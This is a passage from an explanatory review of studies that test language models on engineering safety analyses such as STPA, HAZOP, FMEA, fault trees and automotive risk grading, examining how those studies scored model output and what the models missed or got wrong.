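The wording of the description also affected the results. Tetteh and colleagues wrote a shorter and a longer version with the same components and kept the models fixed. The 66-word version led to 60 cells, the original 227-word version to 48, and the 490-word version to 80. At four cells per control action, that is 15, 12 and 20 control actions for the same system.

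Their newest model, Claude Opus 4.8, also analysed a program that reviews software code. It wrote that the program should treat all submitted code as untrusted, although the description did not mention the danger of malicious code. The tool's standing instructions had already told the model to consider attacks of this kind, so the result is not good evidence that a 2026 model can supply what an engineer forgot.

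It is therefore hard to say how many of the 2024 errors persist. *From Guardrails to Workflows*, Hildebrandt's announcement for a workshop at a 2026 risk assessment conference, still lists invented content, inconsistent reasoning and sensitivity to prompt wording as known limitations. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the satellite test with a model from late 2026, though it would take about two hours. Errors of form, such as ignoring a format or forgetting a rule from an uploaded handbook, are the most likely to have become less common, because models have become much better at following long instructions and a checking program can send a badly formed hazard back for another attempt.

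A fair comparison would also need a realistic human baseline. The newcomers in Thomas's table had a facilitator, and many real teams do not. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a multi-year, government-funded analysis of an important information system. The team was talented but had no experienced facilitator and no formal training in STPA. Thomas and Young scored its work against an industry standard, rating each item from 0 to 3. Of 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start, and the audit covered the whole analysis, not just its first two steps. But the team had used STPA's vocabulary while leaving out most of the required work, which is much the same complaint Thomas made about ChatGPT.

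### What no document contains

The hospital example contains two kinds of omission. The first is the porters who move patients. Almost every large hospital has them, and a better model, or a prompt that asked for every movement of the patient, could have included them the first time. The second is the radiologist who finishes a difficult report before looking at new requests. A protocol will require someone to assess each request promptly, but it won't describe what that person does on a busy afternoon.

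A model can still suggest problems that are common enough to have been studied. When the analyst asked Bard to criticise its own map as an experienced radiographer, it raised staff shortages, anxious patients, language barriers and the fact that scheduling is less orderly than the map implied. Studies of many hospitals describe such problems, and Sujan and colleagues thought that this general knowledge covered the main variations in their example reasonably well. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* cites studies of people disconnecting smoke alarm batteries because of false alarms. A model can therefore suggest that residents disable alarms, but someone has to visit a particular building to find out whether its residents have done so.

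Models can help collect this knowledge by preparing interview questions or turning the answers into a draft control structure. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the researchers used a language model to help them read a concept-of-operations document and reviewed its output by hand. Tetteh and colleagues instructed their model to ask questions when a description was ambiguous, but their main experiments ran unattended, so nobody could answer. Even in an interview, a technician who switches off a door sensor to save time may not want to admit it.

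Choosing the losses is a different problem because it requires a decision. Thomas's list of losses for a satellite includes harm to other operations, such as other companies' satellites. A current model would probably suggest this if asked who else the satellite could affect. But if the operator accepts it as a loss, the analysis will produce further constraints, and meeting them may use fuel, require money or take years off the satellite's service. Laws and contracts settle some of these questions, and a model can look them up. Where they don't, someone with authority over the project has to decide whether harm to another company's satellite counts as a loss. If it is excluded, the analysts should record that decision so that the other company or a regulator can object.

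## Listing unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

After analysts define the losses, hazards and control structure, the rest of STPA consists of answering many similar questions. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with only 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

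Several teams have tested whether language models can write these entries. They rated between 35% and 98% of the output correct and useful, but the two figures measure different things.

### From a cell to a question

Diemert and Weber described their water heater to ChatGPT in four parts: the elements, a short sentence for every arrow in the control structure, constraints such as the temperature range of the incoming water, and the hazard. They called the hazard a "dangerous event" in case the model had learned some other meaning of "hazard". They then used a fixed template to turn each cell into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the controller could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 °C by sending the heater's "enable" signal too early. They asked about "too early" and "too late" separately, and did the same for the two duration errors, so one control action and one hazard produced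 six questions instead of four. ChatGPT answered each in a paragraph of about 120 words.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions in a single prompt. The prompt contained the losses and hazards, an image of the control structure, the four ways a control action can be unsafe, the five parts of an entry, and a few finished examples. GPT-4o returned one entry per line, such as "Autobrake Controller provides Brake command during takeoff roll [H-3]", where H-3 is the hazard of the aircraft leaving its runway or taxiway. A second prompt included the unsafe control actions and asked for 50 loss scenarios. Including the earlier results is a sensible precaution, since Kaya and colleagues found that chatbots failed to follow up on their own previous answers.

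Raeisdanaei and colleagues prefer the single prompt because it gives the model the whole system at once, takes far fewer requests and lets the model avoid repeating itself. But the user chooses how many entries to request, here 50, and nothing in the prompt ensures that they cover every cell.

A third approach is to have the model work through a checklist for one control action at a time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used six headings, including a command given in the wrong sequence, to examine how data scientists modify language models that call other software. It reports that models were effective at exploring problems systematically this way, but gives an example instead of a score.

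### Three water heaters in 2023

Diemert and Weber ran the earliest of these tests, on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3. Their simplest heater had a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer. They made it more complex by adding valves to control the flow in and out, and a second feedback loop within the physical equipment.

The two authors, both experienced with STPA, read all 78 answers and sorted every word into one of three categories, usually a whole sentence at a time. One category, "correct but not useful", covered repetition and general advice, such as a reminder that the controller should monitor the temperature. The two worked separately, then discussed their differences. Agreement after discussion was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but that does not show how often they had agreed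 beforehand.

| | Simplest heater | Middle version | Most complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6 | 28 | 44 |
| Words correct and useful | 49% | 44% | 28% |
| Words correct but not useful | 40% | 39% | 36% |
| Words incorrect | 11% | 17% | 36% |
| Answers with some useful text | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Answers with some incorrect text | 3 | 14 | 29 |

Across all three versions, 35% of the words were correct and useful, 38% were correct but not useful, and 27% were incorrect. Quality fell as the heater became more complex, and Diemert and Weber found the rise in incorrect words statistically significant. However, their test treats each word as a separate observation, and words in the same sentence almost always received the same mark. The trend is weaker when counting whole answers, with errors in half of them for each of the two simpler versions and in about two-thirds for the most complex.

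Diemert and Weber highlight that 50 of the 78 answers (64%) contained something useful. The other 28 are more worrying. A correct "yes" or "no" counted as useful, so these answers presumably got the basic question wrong, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

Diemert and Weber found a benefit that the scores don't measure. Reading ChatGPT's explanations, even faulty ones, made them think critically and sometimes led them to an insight that was not in the answer. They also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "unlikely" and "no" interchangeably. In STPA these are different answers, because an unlikely route to a hazard still belongs in the table.

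### What "may outperform human experts" rests on

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's work with analyses that human experts had already published. One system was automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. The other was electricity demand management, which adjusts customers' consumption to protect the grid. They divided the work between people and ChatGPT in three ways:

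- An expert asks once for a complete STPA and accepts the result.
- An expert asks for each step in turn but does not review the answers.
- Experts review and rewrite each answer before they ask for the next step.

Qi and colleagues compared the schemes on one control action per system. The published analyses list four unsafe control actions for the brake command and six for the electricity system's request for extra capacity. The single-request scheme missed two of the four for braking: braking when there is no risk of collision, and braking for too long or too short a time. They report that the other two schemes found everything in the published analyses and more, and that the third scheme did best. From this they conclude that ChatGPT "may outperform human experts" if people design its use carefully. In the journal version, *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (2025),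 they write slightly more cautiously that ChatGPT "has the potential" to do so.

The transcripts that Qi and colleagues published with their paper give this conclusion little support. For the second scheme, their own comparison matches ChatGPT's braking answer to only three of the four published entries. The missing entry is the most obvious one, that the system does not brake at all. In the third scheme, that entry appears only in the version the experts had rewritten, and Qi and colleagues scored that version. They also matched entries generously, counting ChatGPT's "too much or too little force" as a match for braking too long or too short, although force and duration are different errors.

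In the electricity example, one entry in the experts' rewritten list repeats the published analysis word for word and does not appear in ChatGPT's answer, so the experts probably had the published analysis in front of them. If so, the comparison is between experts who had both ChatGPT and the earlier results and the people who produced those results without either. Finding out what ChatGPT contributed would have required the same experts to do a similar analysis without it.

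The published analyses were also easy to improve on. The braking analysis lists "faulty brake" as a hazard, though STPA treats it as a cause, and one of its four unsafe control actions doesn't specify the context in which not providing a brake command causes a hazard. Some of the "new" items found with ChatGPT have similar faults. Misclassifying an obstacle, for example, is a reason a controller might brake wrongly, so it belongs in step 4.

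Qi and colleagues rated the third scheme as needing the most expert skill and time. They did not compare the time it takes with the time experts would need without ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether the experts saved any work.

Their other two experiments used more control actions and are more informative. In the first, they asked for unsafe control actions for 54 control actions from control structures at three levels of complexity. They found no significant difference between the levels in the number or the share of correct entries. The margin of error on the share rules out a fall of more than about nine percentage points, so a decline as steep as the one in the water heater test would have shown up. The form of the question may explain the contrast. Diemert and Weber made ChatGPT answer every cell, including the hard ones, whereas a model that only has to list some unsafe control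 actions can list only the ones that are easy to write.

In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 38 control actions from the electricity system with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with general advice on prompting (such as giving the model the role of a safety expert), and an STPA prompt that named the controller, the command and the parts of an unsafe control action. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct entries by about nine percentage points over the plain question, but it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than the general advice did. Qi and colleagues think the stricter format made ChatGPT more conservative. If that holds for newer models, a structured request may make a list more accurate but shorter, unless software requires an answer for every cell, as the tool by Tetteh and colleagues does.

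### Fifty of each from GPT-4o

Raeisdanaei and colleagues report the highest scores. They gave GPT-4o the STPA Handbook's control structure for aircraft wheel brakes, and people familiar with STPA labelled its output with almost the same three categories that Diemert and Weber used.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
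| 50 loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The loss scenarios scored higher, which is surprising because analysts find step 4 the hardest to do systematically. One reason is that the prompt required much less than a full loss scenario. Each scenario had to name a hazard, but a link to an unsafe control action was optional. Raeisdanaei and colleagues print the first five, including a structural failure of the wing that results in a loss of airframe integrity and a failure of a ground proximity system that brings the aircraft close to other objects. All five begin with a malfunction, failure or error, and none explains why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a correct one would not be carried out. They resemble the component failures that ChatGPT kept listing as hazards in Thomas's 2024 satellite test. STPA is supposed to add scenarios in which nothing has broken, like the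 one about the water heater's thermometer, and a model could score 98% here without producing any.

The raters were also lenient about relevance. The list of hazards in the prompt mixed those of an aircraft with some from the handbook's other examples, including a satellite and a nuclear power station. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were linked to these extra hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data, which is unrelated to wheel brakes. The raters marked all 22 correct and useful, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues define an incorrect item as one that doesn't pertain to the system or its environment, or that the model has made up. They defend the marks by saying that the handbook allows scenarios without a link to a specific unsafe control action, but this doesn't address whether the scenarios are relevant to the system. If all 22 counted as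 irrelevant, the score would be 27 out of 50, or 54%. That is a strict reading, because one of the extra hazards, a vehicle coming too close to terrain, could apply to an aircraft.

The unsafe control actions were more specific to the system because each had to use a command from the diagram, but their quality still varied. "Autobrake Controller provides Brake command during takeoff roll" gives an engineer a clear condition to prevent. In another of the first five entries, the brake system control unit does not engage the automatic brakes "when required", and the engineer has to work out when that is. GPT-4o linked that entry to aircraft flying too close together, a hazard that wheel brakes can hardly affect.

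The paper's abstract says that the method was validated on "real-world STPA models", but every system in the experiments comes from the handbook. Besides the wheel brakes, Raeisdanaei and colleagues used five of the handbook's examples to test whether GPT-4o could identify which losses follow from which hazards. Across 75 pairs, it found every link that the handbook lists. It also proposed some that the handbook does not list, and these made up half of its links for a radiation therapy machine. At least one of them looks right. It connects the exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, which the handbook does not do. The model did this useful clerical work well, but checking links is much easier than finding a loss scenario.

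There is otherwise little evidence on step 4. Qi and colleagues stopped at step 3, and Diemert and Weber saw causes only where ChatGPT's explanation included one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used a model to draft loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, but warns that this does not guarantee full coverage.

### Why the success rates differ

| | Diemert and Weber | Qi and colleagues | Raeisdanaei and colleagues |
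|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT with GPT-3, January 2023 | ChatGPT, 2023 | GPT-4o |
| Request | A yes-or-no question for each cell | A list, with or without expert review | 50 entries in one prompt |
| Finished examples in the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| What the raters marked | Each word of a long answer | Each unsafe control action | Each one-line entry |
| Raters | The two authors | Expert teams | A group familiar with STPA |
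| Main result | 35% of words correct and useful | All published entries found, after experts' edits | 78% and 98% of entries correct and useful |

Better models account for some of the gap. GPT-4o is much more capable than GPT-3, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas in which about half of ChatGPT-4's output was correct. The three results rise in the order the models were released, but the prompts, systems and scoring also changed, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to the model. Nobody appears to have repeated any of these tests with a model from late 2026. Such a model would be unlikely to make the simple physical mistakes that ChatGPT made about the water heater, and this would be easy to check with Diemert and Weber's question template.

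GPT-4o also had more help. Its prompt included examples of good entries, and the model may have seen the whole exercise in training. The handbook has been freely available since 2018, and its worked example includes the automatic controller braking during takeoff, which is the second entry on GPT-4o's list. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the training data. They judged the output largely new compared with the examples in the prompt, but that comparison does not cover the rest of the handbook. If an engineer used GPT-4o on an unpublished design, the model would not have seen the analysis beforehand.

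Scores also depend on how much text is graded as one unit, because a long paragraph has more room for repetition or error than a line containing a single claim. If ChatGPT had answered the water heater questions with only a correct "yes" or "no", it could have scored 100% while telling the analysts less.

The largest difference is where the items came from. Diemert and Weber chose the questions, so their score covers ChatGPT's answers for every cell they asked about. GPT-4o generated its own list of 50 unsafe control actions, and the raters judged only those, so the 78% measures precision. Assuming the 39 good entries are all different, GPT-4o would have found 87% of the unsafe control actions if a complete analysis of the wheel brakes contained 45, but only about a third if it contained 120. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not compare the 50 entries with a reference analysis, so their result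 fits either case. An engineer who deletes the eleven bad entries still has to find out what is missing.

### Asking about every combination

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026), a more recent study, measures how much an open request leaves out. Chen and Fleming gave descriptions of 100 patented systems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen VL-Max, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. When the prompt just asked for every safety concern, the models produced an average of about four unsafe control actions per patent. When a program went through the combinations one by one, the average was about 111.

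The models first extract the sensors, controllers and actuators (the parts that carry out commands, such as valves and motors) from the patent. The program then combines every sensor, controller and actuator with every way that control can be unsafe. Three sensors, one controller, two actuators and four unsafe modes give 3 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 24 entries. The increase from 4 to 111 therefore comes largely from multiplying these combinations. Chen and Fleming do not report how many of the 111 entries are correct. An ordinary STPA table would also give a smaller total because it has no separate cell for each sensor. Analysts normally consider faulty or missing readings in step 4.

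Chen and Fleming scored the models' lists of sensors and actuators against a reference, so this is one of the few tests to report recall. With a single question, the models found 66% of the parts (recall), and 57% of their answers were right (precision). Combining the answers to four differently worded questions raised recall to 92% but cut precision to 17%. The models then checked each candidate against the patent four times and kept those confirmed by a majority of the checks, which raised precision to 74% and lowered recall to 81%. Chen and Fleming mention 92% recall and 74% precision together when they discuss the method's limits, but no single set-up achieved both.

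The theory predicts that the share of parts missed falls exponentially with the number of questions. If each question independently misses 34% of the parts, two questions should find 88% and four should find nearly 99%. Two did find 88%, but four found only 92%. Some parts were evidently hard to find however the question was worded, so there is a limit to how many omissions asking the same model again can fix.

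One mistake in the list of parts can add or remove several entries in the table. In the example with 24 entries, listing a sensor that doesn't exist would add eight. Chen and Fleming say that most of the errors are duplicates, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same device, and a reviewer can merge those. Leaving out one of the two actuators would remove twelve entries and, as with the train's forgotten technician, no blank would show that they were missing.

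## Filling in HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree documents

HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis are older than STPA and more widely used, and each also gives a language model something to fill in. Take a chemical reactor that produces heat. Cooling water reaches it through one valve, and either of two pumps can supply enough. The three methods record the danger of overheating in different forms:

| Method | What the model fills in | Example |
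|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Deviation, cause, consequence, safeguard | No flow of cooling water; the valve sticks shut; the reactor overheats and may burst; a high-temperature alarm |
| FMEA | Component, failure mode, effect, ratings | Cooling valve; sticks shut; the reactor overheats; severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 2 |
| Fault tree | Events joined by AND and OR gates | Reactor overheats = valve sticks shut OR (pump 1 stops AND pump 2 stops) |

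The ratings in an FMEA usually run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice in time. Analysts multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 2 = 54.

These forms differ in how much can be filled in before the analysis starts. In HAZOP, software can use the guide words to create a grid of rows in advance. An FMEA takes its rows from the parts list, but the list doesn't determine how many failure modes each part has. A fault tree starts with only the unwanted event at the top, and the analyst has to identify every event below it and decide when to stop. A program can therefore flag a HAZOP deviation that nobody has answered, but a fault tree with a missing branch looks finished.

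### Similar wording, invalid scenarios

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

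All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, which presumably means they made sense as descriptions of what could happen in the plant.

Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The similarity figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. For text, precision is typically the share of the model's words that have a match in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that have a match in the model's text. Suppose the experts wrote "gas outlet valve fails closed, pressure rises, vessel may rupture" and a model wrote "gas outlet valve fails open, pressure rises, vessel may rupture". Nine of the ten words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. But the model's scenario is wrong, because opening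 the outlet lets gas escape and the pressure falls.

Some similarity measures compare meanings instead of exact words. They would rate "blocked vapour line" as similar to "gas outlet valve fails closed", although the two phrases share no words. But "open" and "closed" occur in much the same sentences, so these measures tend to rate them as similar too.

Two worksheets about the same plant also share equipment names, guide words and stock phrases, regardless of whether their scenarios are valid. If the causes in the experts' own worksheet were shuffled so that each was beside the wrong deviation, a simple word-overlap score for the whole document would stay at 100%, but hardly any scenario would make sense. A figure such as 86% therefore shows mainly that a model can write in the style of a HAZOP worksheet. To check whether the scenarios are valid, someone has to follow each one from cause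 to consequence, or trust another model to do so.

Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its valid share was within the reported range, about 6 to 13 of them were valid, and an engineer would have had to find and reject the other 21 to 28. Llama was the cheapest model, at 1.1 cents per worksheet. An engineer paid $60 an hour costs more than that every second, so review time adds far more to the total cost than the draft does.

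The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. A procedure such as checking a gauge every hour depends on an operator, while a relief valve opens without one. Relief valves and automatic shutdowns normally appear on a piping and instrumentation diagram, so a model that read the drawing well could have listed the ones already there. A model can write "train the operators" in almost any row without reading the drawing. Gemini named the most safeguards, 1.79 per deviation, but a second procedure adds little if it depends on the same operator.

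GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about the direction of pressure changes. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from late 2026.

### Better prompts and simulated plants

Lee and colleagues suggest better prompting as one remedy. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues tried several prompting techniques when analysing a portable system for producing water (*AI-assisted HAZOP*, 2025, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026). They split the analysis across several prompts and gave the model finished examples. They also used "chain of thought", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "atom of thought", which breaks a question into smaller ones that the model can answer separately.

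Experts on the water system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. These criteria are much closer to what an engineer needs to know than text similarity is. Fulford and colleagues focused on the early stages of hazard identification, and they advise that AI tools can help with some parts of a safety assessment but that others still call for caution. Their system and scoring differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so we can't tell from this study how many of the invalid plant scenarios better prompts would have prevented.

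Such comparisons are difficult because few HAZOP worksheets from real plants are available to score results against. Liang and Sin therefore rely on experts' opinions of the results when they compare different models and ways of dividing the work in their HAZOP workflow.

Software can also test a scenario by simulating the plant. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes the company's workflow, which starts from a computer model of a process. The program generates equipment failures, runs each one on a copy of the simulated plant, and returns HAZOP rows with the simulation results as evidence. If the gas outlet valve fails open in a sound simulation, the pressure falls, so this test would rule out the mistaken scenario. The workflow covers only the equipment and behaviour in the simulation, which may not include a fitter leaving a valve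 shut after maintenance. Equinor still requires a person to review the results.

### HAZOP software on the market

Few HAZOP tools on sale in 2024 used a language model. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024), a paper for an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium, examined 18 products through demonstrations, trials and discussions with suppliers. Ten were templates for entering and storing study results. Another six added libraries of guide words, common causes and similar material, but people still had to choose and write the entries. Only two used artificial intelligence, and only one of those used a language model.

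Kairos HAZOP Assistant, the one without a language model, resembles the older expert systems. It recognises equipment labels on the plant drawing, links them to stored failures and consequences, and uses rules to trace how a deviation spreads. It costs at least $5,000 a month. Users generally liked it because it spared them data entry, but they still needed workshops and experienced staff to interpret complex scenarios.

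Users of SALUS HAZOP AI, a tool from a process safety firm in Aberdeen, typed in a description of the process and its equipment. The software searched a database of past incidents and good practice, and a language model then produced a list of relevant incidents, questions for the team and a partly completed HAZOP table. More than 150 people signed up for trials and 70 companies booked demonstrations. Users found the typing cumbersome and wanted a tool that could read plant drawings. Accuracy fell when a process differed from the examples supplied, and the model sometimes invented details or whole incidents. An invented incident could badly mislead a HAZOP team, because engineers treat past incidents as evidence of what can happen.

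In *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, published in The Chemical Engineer, the tool's makers said they planned to let users build process diagrams by dragging and dropping symbols. However, Elhosary and colleagues report that development has halted.

Elhosary and colleagues conclude that the two AI tools significantly reduce the need for experts and the time and cost of a study. This is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list, which include high cost, time-consuming workshops and continued dependence on experienced people. They did not time the same study with and without a tool. Suppliers have probably added language models to more products since 2024, but *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety*, a review posted in June 2026, found that most such systems were still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

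### What an FMEA score counts

An FMEA row has to be specific to be useful. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a car industry standard about the motor that raises a window. In the failure mode, the part that switches current between the motor's coils sometimes connects the wrong ones. The effect, rated 6 for severity, is that the motor turns too slowly and with too little force. The cause is that the piece holding the carbon brushes bends where it touches a brush. A model could fill the same fields with "motor fails", "window does not move" and "wear", but a designer could not work out from these what to change.

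*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a test of general-purpose models on several car systems. The paper was presented in April 2026 at a congress of SAE, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The models read each system's architecture diagram, listed and classified its components and signals, and filled in an FMEA form with failure modes, causes and ratings. The researchers compared the results with a reference that functional safety experts had validated.

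The models extracted signals and sorted components with 92% accuracy. The figure for their severity, occurrence and detectability ratings was lower, at 70% to 90%. Neither figure measures whether the failure modes were correct or the list was complete. A model could read every component correctly, give sensible ratings to the failures it listed, and still omit the most important failure.

Accuracy for single ratings is also higher than accuracy for whole rows. If errors in the three ratings were independent, a model that got each rating right 70% of the time would get all three right in 34% of rows (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and one that got each right 90% of the time would do so in 73%. Errors may well cluster in the same rows, which would raise both figures. But the risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, so a single rating of 8 instead of 4 doubles it.

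Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy found that badly drawn or complex diagrams markedly reduced accuracy. If a model overlooks a sensor, the form will have no row for it, just as there were no cells for the technician forgotten in the train example.

The models were also unreliable at devising new detection measures, such as a test or a monitoring circuit that would reveal a fault before it caused harm. This is design work that requires an engineer to know what signal the fault would produce and what in the system could detect it, and it is one of the main ways an FMEA improves a product. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy rely on expert review to make up for these weaknesses, but still expect automation to save much of the manual effort.

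### Failures that earlier experts had missed

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could add anything to an FMEA that experts had already done. They studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based program that marks out tumours and organs on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. Human teams had analysed it twice, listing 68 possible failures in one part of the program and later 290 across the whole workflow.

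A team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for more failure modes. Each member chose a model and a way of prompting it, and some supplied the user manual. The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 44 as irrelevant or too vague and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes.

The team then rated these without consulting the models' scores. Only three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three were about people's responsibilities. In the highest-rated one, which scored 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, users skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. In another, staff silently leave responsibility to someone else, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines on the scan.

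Clinical users at two South African centres thought these risks were plausible, though they already had safeguards against them. The top risk resembles an entry in an earlier analysis, "necessary physics QA not performed", but Nair and colleagues argue that the earlier entry was caused by people trusting the automated plan too much, and the new one by confusion over roles. These causes are hard to tell apart when a user assumes the software has checked everything.

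Even so, the models helped a team with at least three years' experience of the program to record risks that two careful human analyses had left out. The study can't show how much of this was due to the models, because no similar team spent the same time looking again without them.

The models were much less useful for deciding which risks mattered. Their average risk priority number for the 79 failures was 110, while the experts' was 36. The models gave higher ratings for severity (7.3 compared with 4.1) and difficulty of detection (5.4 compared with 2.8). When two models proposed the same failure, the team kept the higher score, which must have widened the gap somewhat. The models' average was so close to the high-risk threshold of 125 that their ratings would probably have marked many more than three failures as high risk, making the three about responsibility harder to pick out.

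### The missing pair

A fault tree is easier to check than a worksheet because its gates have an exact meaning. In 2024, engineers at the French electricity company EDF asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three components, any two of which are enough to keep it working. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, print its answers. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to calculate how likely an accident is.)

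Such a system fails when any two components fail. The tree therefore needs an AND gate for each pair (A and B, A and C, B and C), with an OR gate above them. Copilot wrote the first two pairs but left out B and C. According to its tree, the system can't fail while A works, even if B and C have both failed.

The omission also makes the system look safer than it is. If each component fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.000298 when *p* is 0.01. Copilot's tree requires A to fail together with B or C, which gives 2*p*² − *p*³, or 0.000199, about a third too low.

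When the engineers told Copilot that one combination was missing, it added it. But when they gave it the faulty tree and a description of the system and asked it to find a possible error, it found none until they changed "two out of three components" to "any two out of three components". Other wordings of the original request produced a tree with four components and a tree for a system that needs only one of three components.

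Copilot also had trouble explaining a finished tree. For the system that needs only one of its three components to work, it correctly wrote that all three must fail before the system does. But it then wrote that the system had no redundancy because the failure of any one component would stop it.

Rychkov and colleagues concluded that engineers would need automatic ways to verify such trees. That is simple in this example, because three components that either work or fail have only eight possible combinations, and a short program can compare the tree with the requirement in each one. Engineers can also produce fault trees without a language model. EDF has long used software that converts a system diagram into a fault tree by fixed rules, so at least the same diagram always produces the same tree.

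Rychkov and colleagues later added a note that newer GPT models had answered all the examples correctly at the first attempt. There seems to be no published test of how well models from late 2026 write fault trees for real systems, but *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well somewhat older models use them. Each model received a finished tree, with 140 nodes on average, and had to find every fault by questioning a simulated user who gave vague answers and later corrected an earlier statement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all the faults in 54% of cases, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so in 41%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor planning. Because these long conversations test much more than an understanding of AND and OR, the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could draft a sound tree.

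To build the test, experts wrote three trees by hand, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123 from a written definition of the format and the experts' examples. Experts then reviewed the drafts for logical errors. Models can evidently draft large trees that reviewers can make usable. However, these trees described general failure scenarios in fields such as energy and aerospace, and nobody had to compare them with a particular plant.

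That comparison can change the calculated risk more than adding a missing gate does. Suppose the three components in the EDF example are pumps that share one power supply, which fails with probability 0.001. The corrected tree still gives a risk of 0.000298, but the real risk is about 0.0013, more than four times as high. The request to Copilot did not mention a shared power supply, and a program that checked all eight combinations of pump failures would not reveal it. An engineer would have to look at the electrical drawings or ask whoever wired the pumps.

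## Rating risk in automotive and machinery analyses

Once engineers have identified the hazardous events for a car or industrial machine, standards require them to grade each one. The grade determines how rigorously they must develop and test the safeguards against it. Because a grade is a single letter or mark, researchers can compare a model's grade with an expert's much more easily than they can compare two worksheets.

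### From three ratings to an ASIL

In HARA, the team rates each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure describes how often the driving situation arises, whether or not anything malfunctions. E1 means less than once a year for most drivers, and E4 means on almost every drive.
- Controllability describes whether the driver, or someone else at risk, could avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could. At C3, fewer than 90% could.

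A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the version from the 2011 edition. These are its grades for the worst severity, S3:

| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
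| C3 | A | B | C | D |

At S2 every grade is one step lower, and at S1 two steps lower, but never below QM. Every grade in the table therefore follows from the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If any rating is 0, the result is QM whatever the others are.

The grade affects how much work follows. At ASIL B, for example, the standard recommends that engineers inject faults into the software to see how it responds, and at ASIL D it highly recommends this. Khastgir and colleagues say that higher grades cost considerably more, so the industry is always drawn towards lower ones.

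They also point out that ISO 26262 gives sample tables for the three ratings but no method for choosing them. Two teams can rate the same event differently, and one team can rate it differently at different times. When Khastgir and colleagues gave functional safety experts written rules for severity and controllability, the ratings varied less, but some variation remained where the rules were open to interpretation.

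### One rating, two grades

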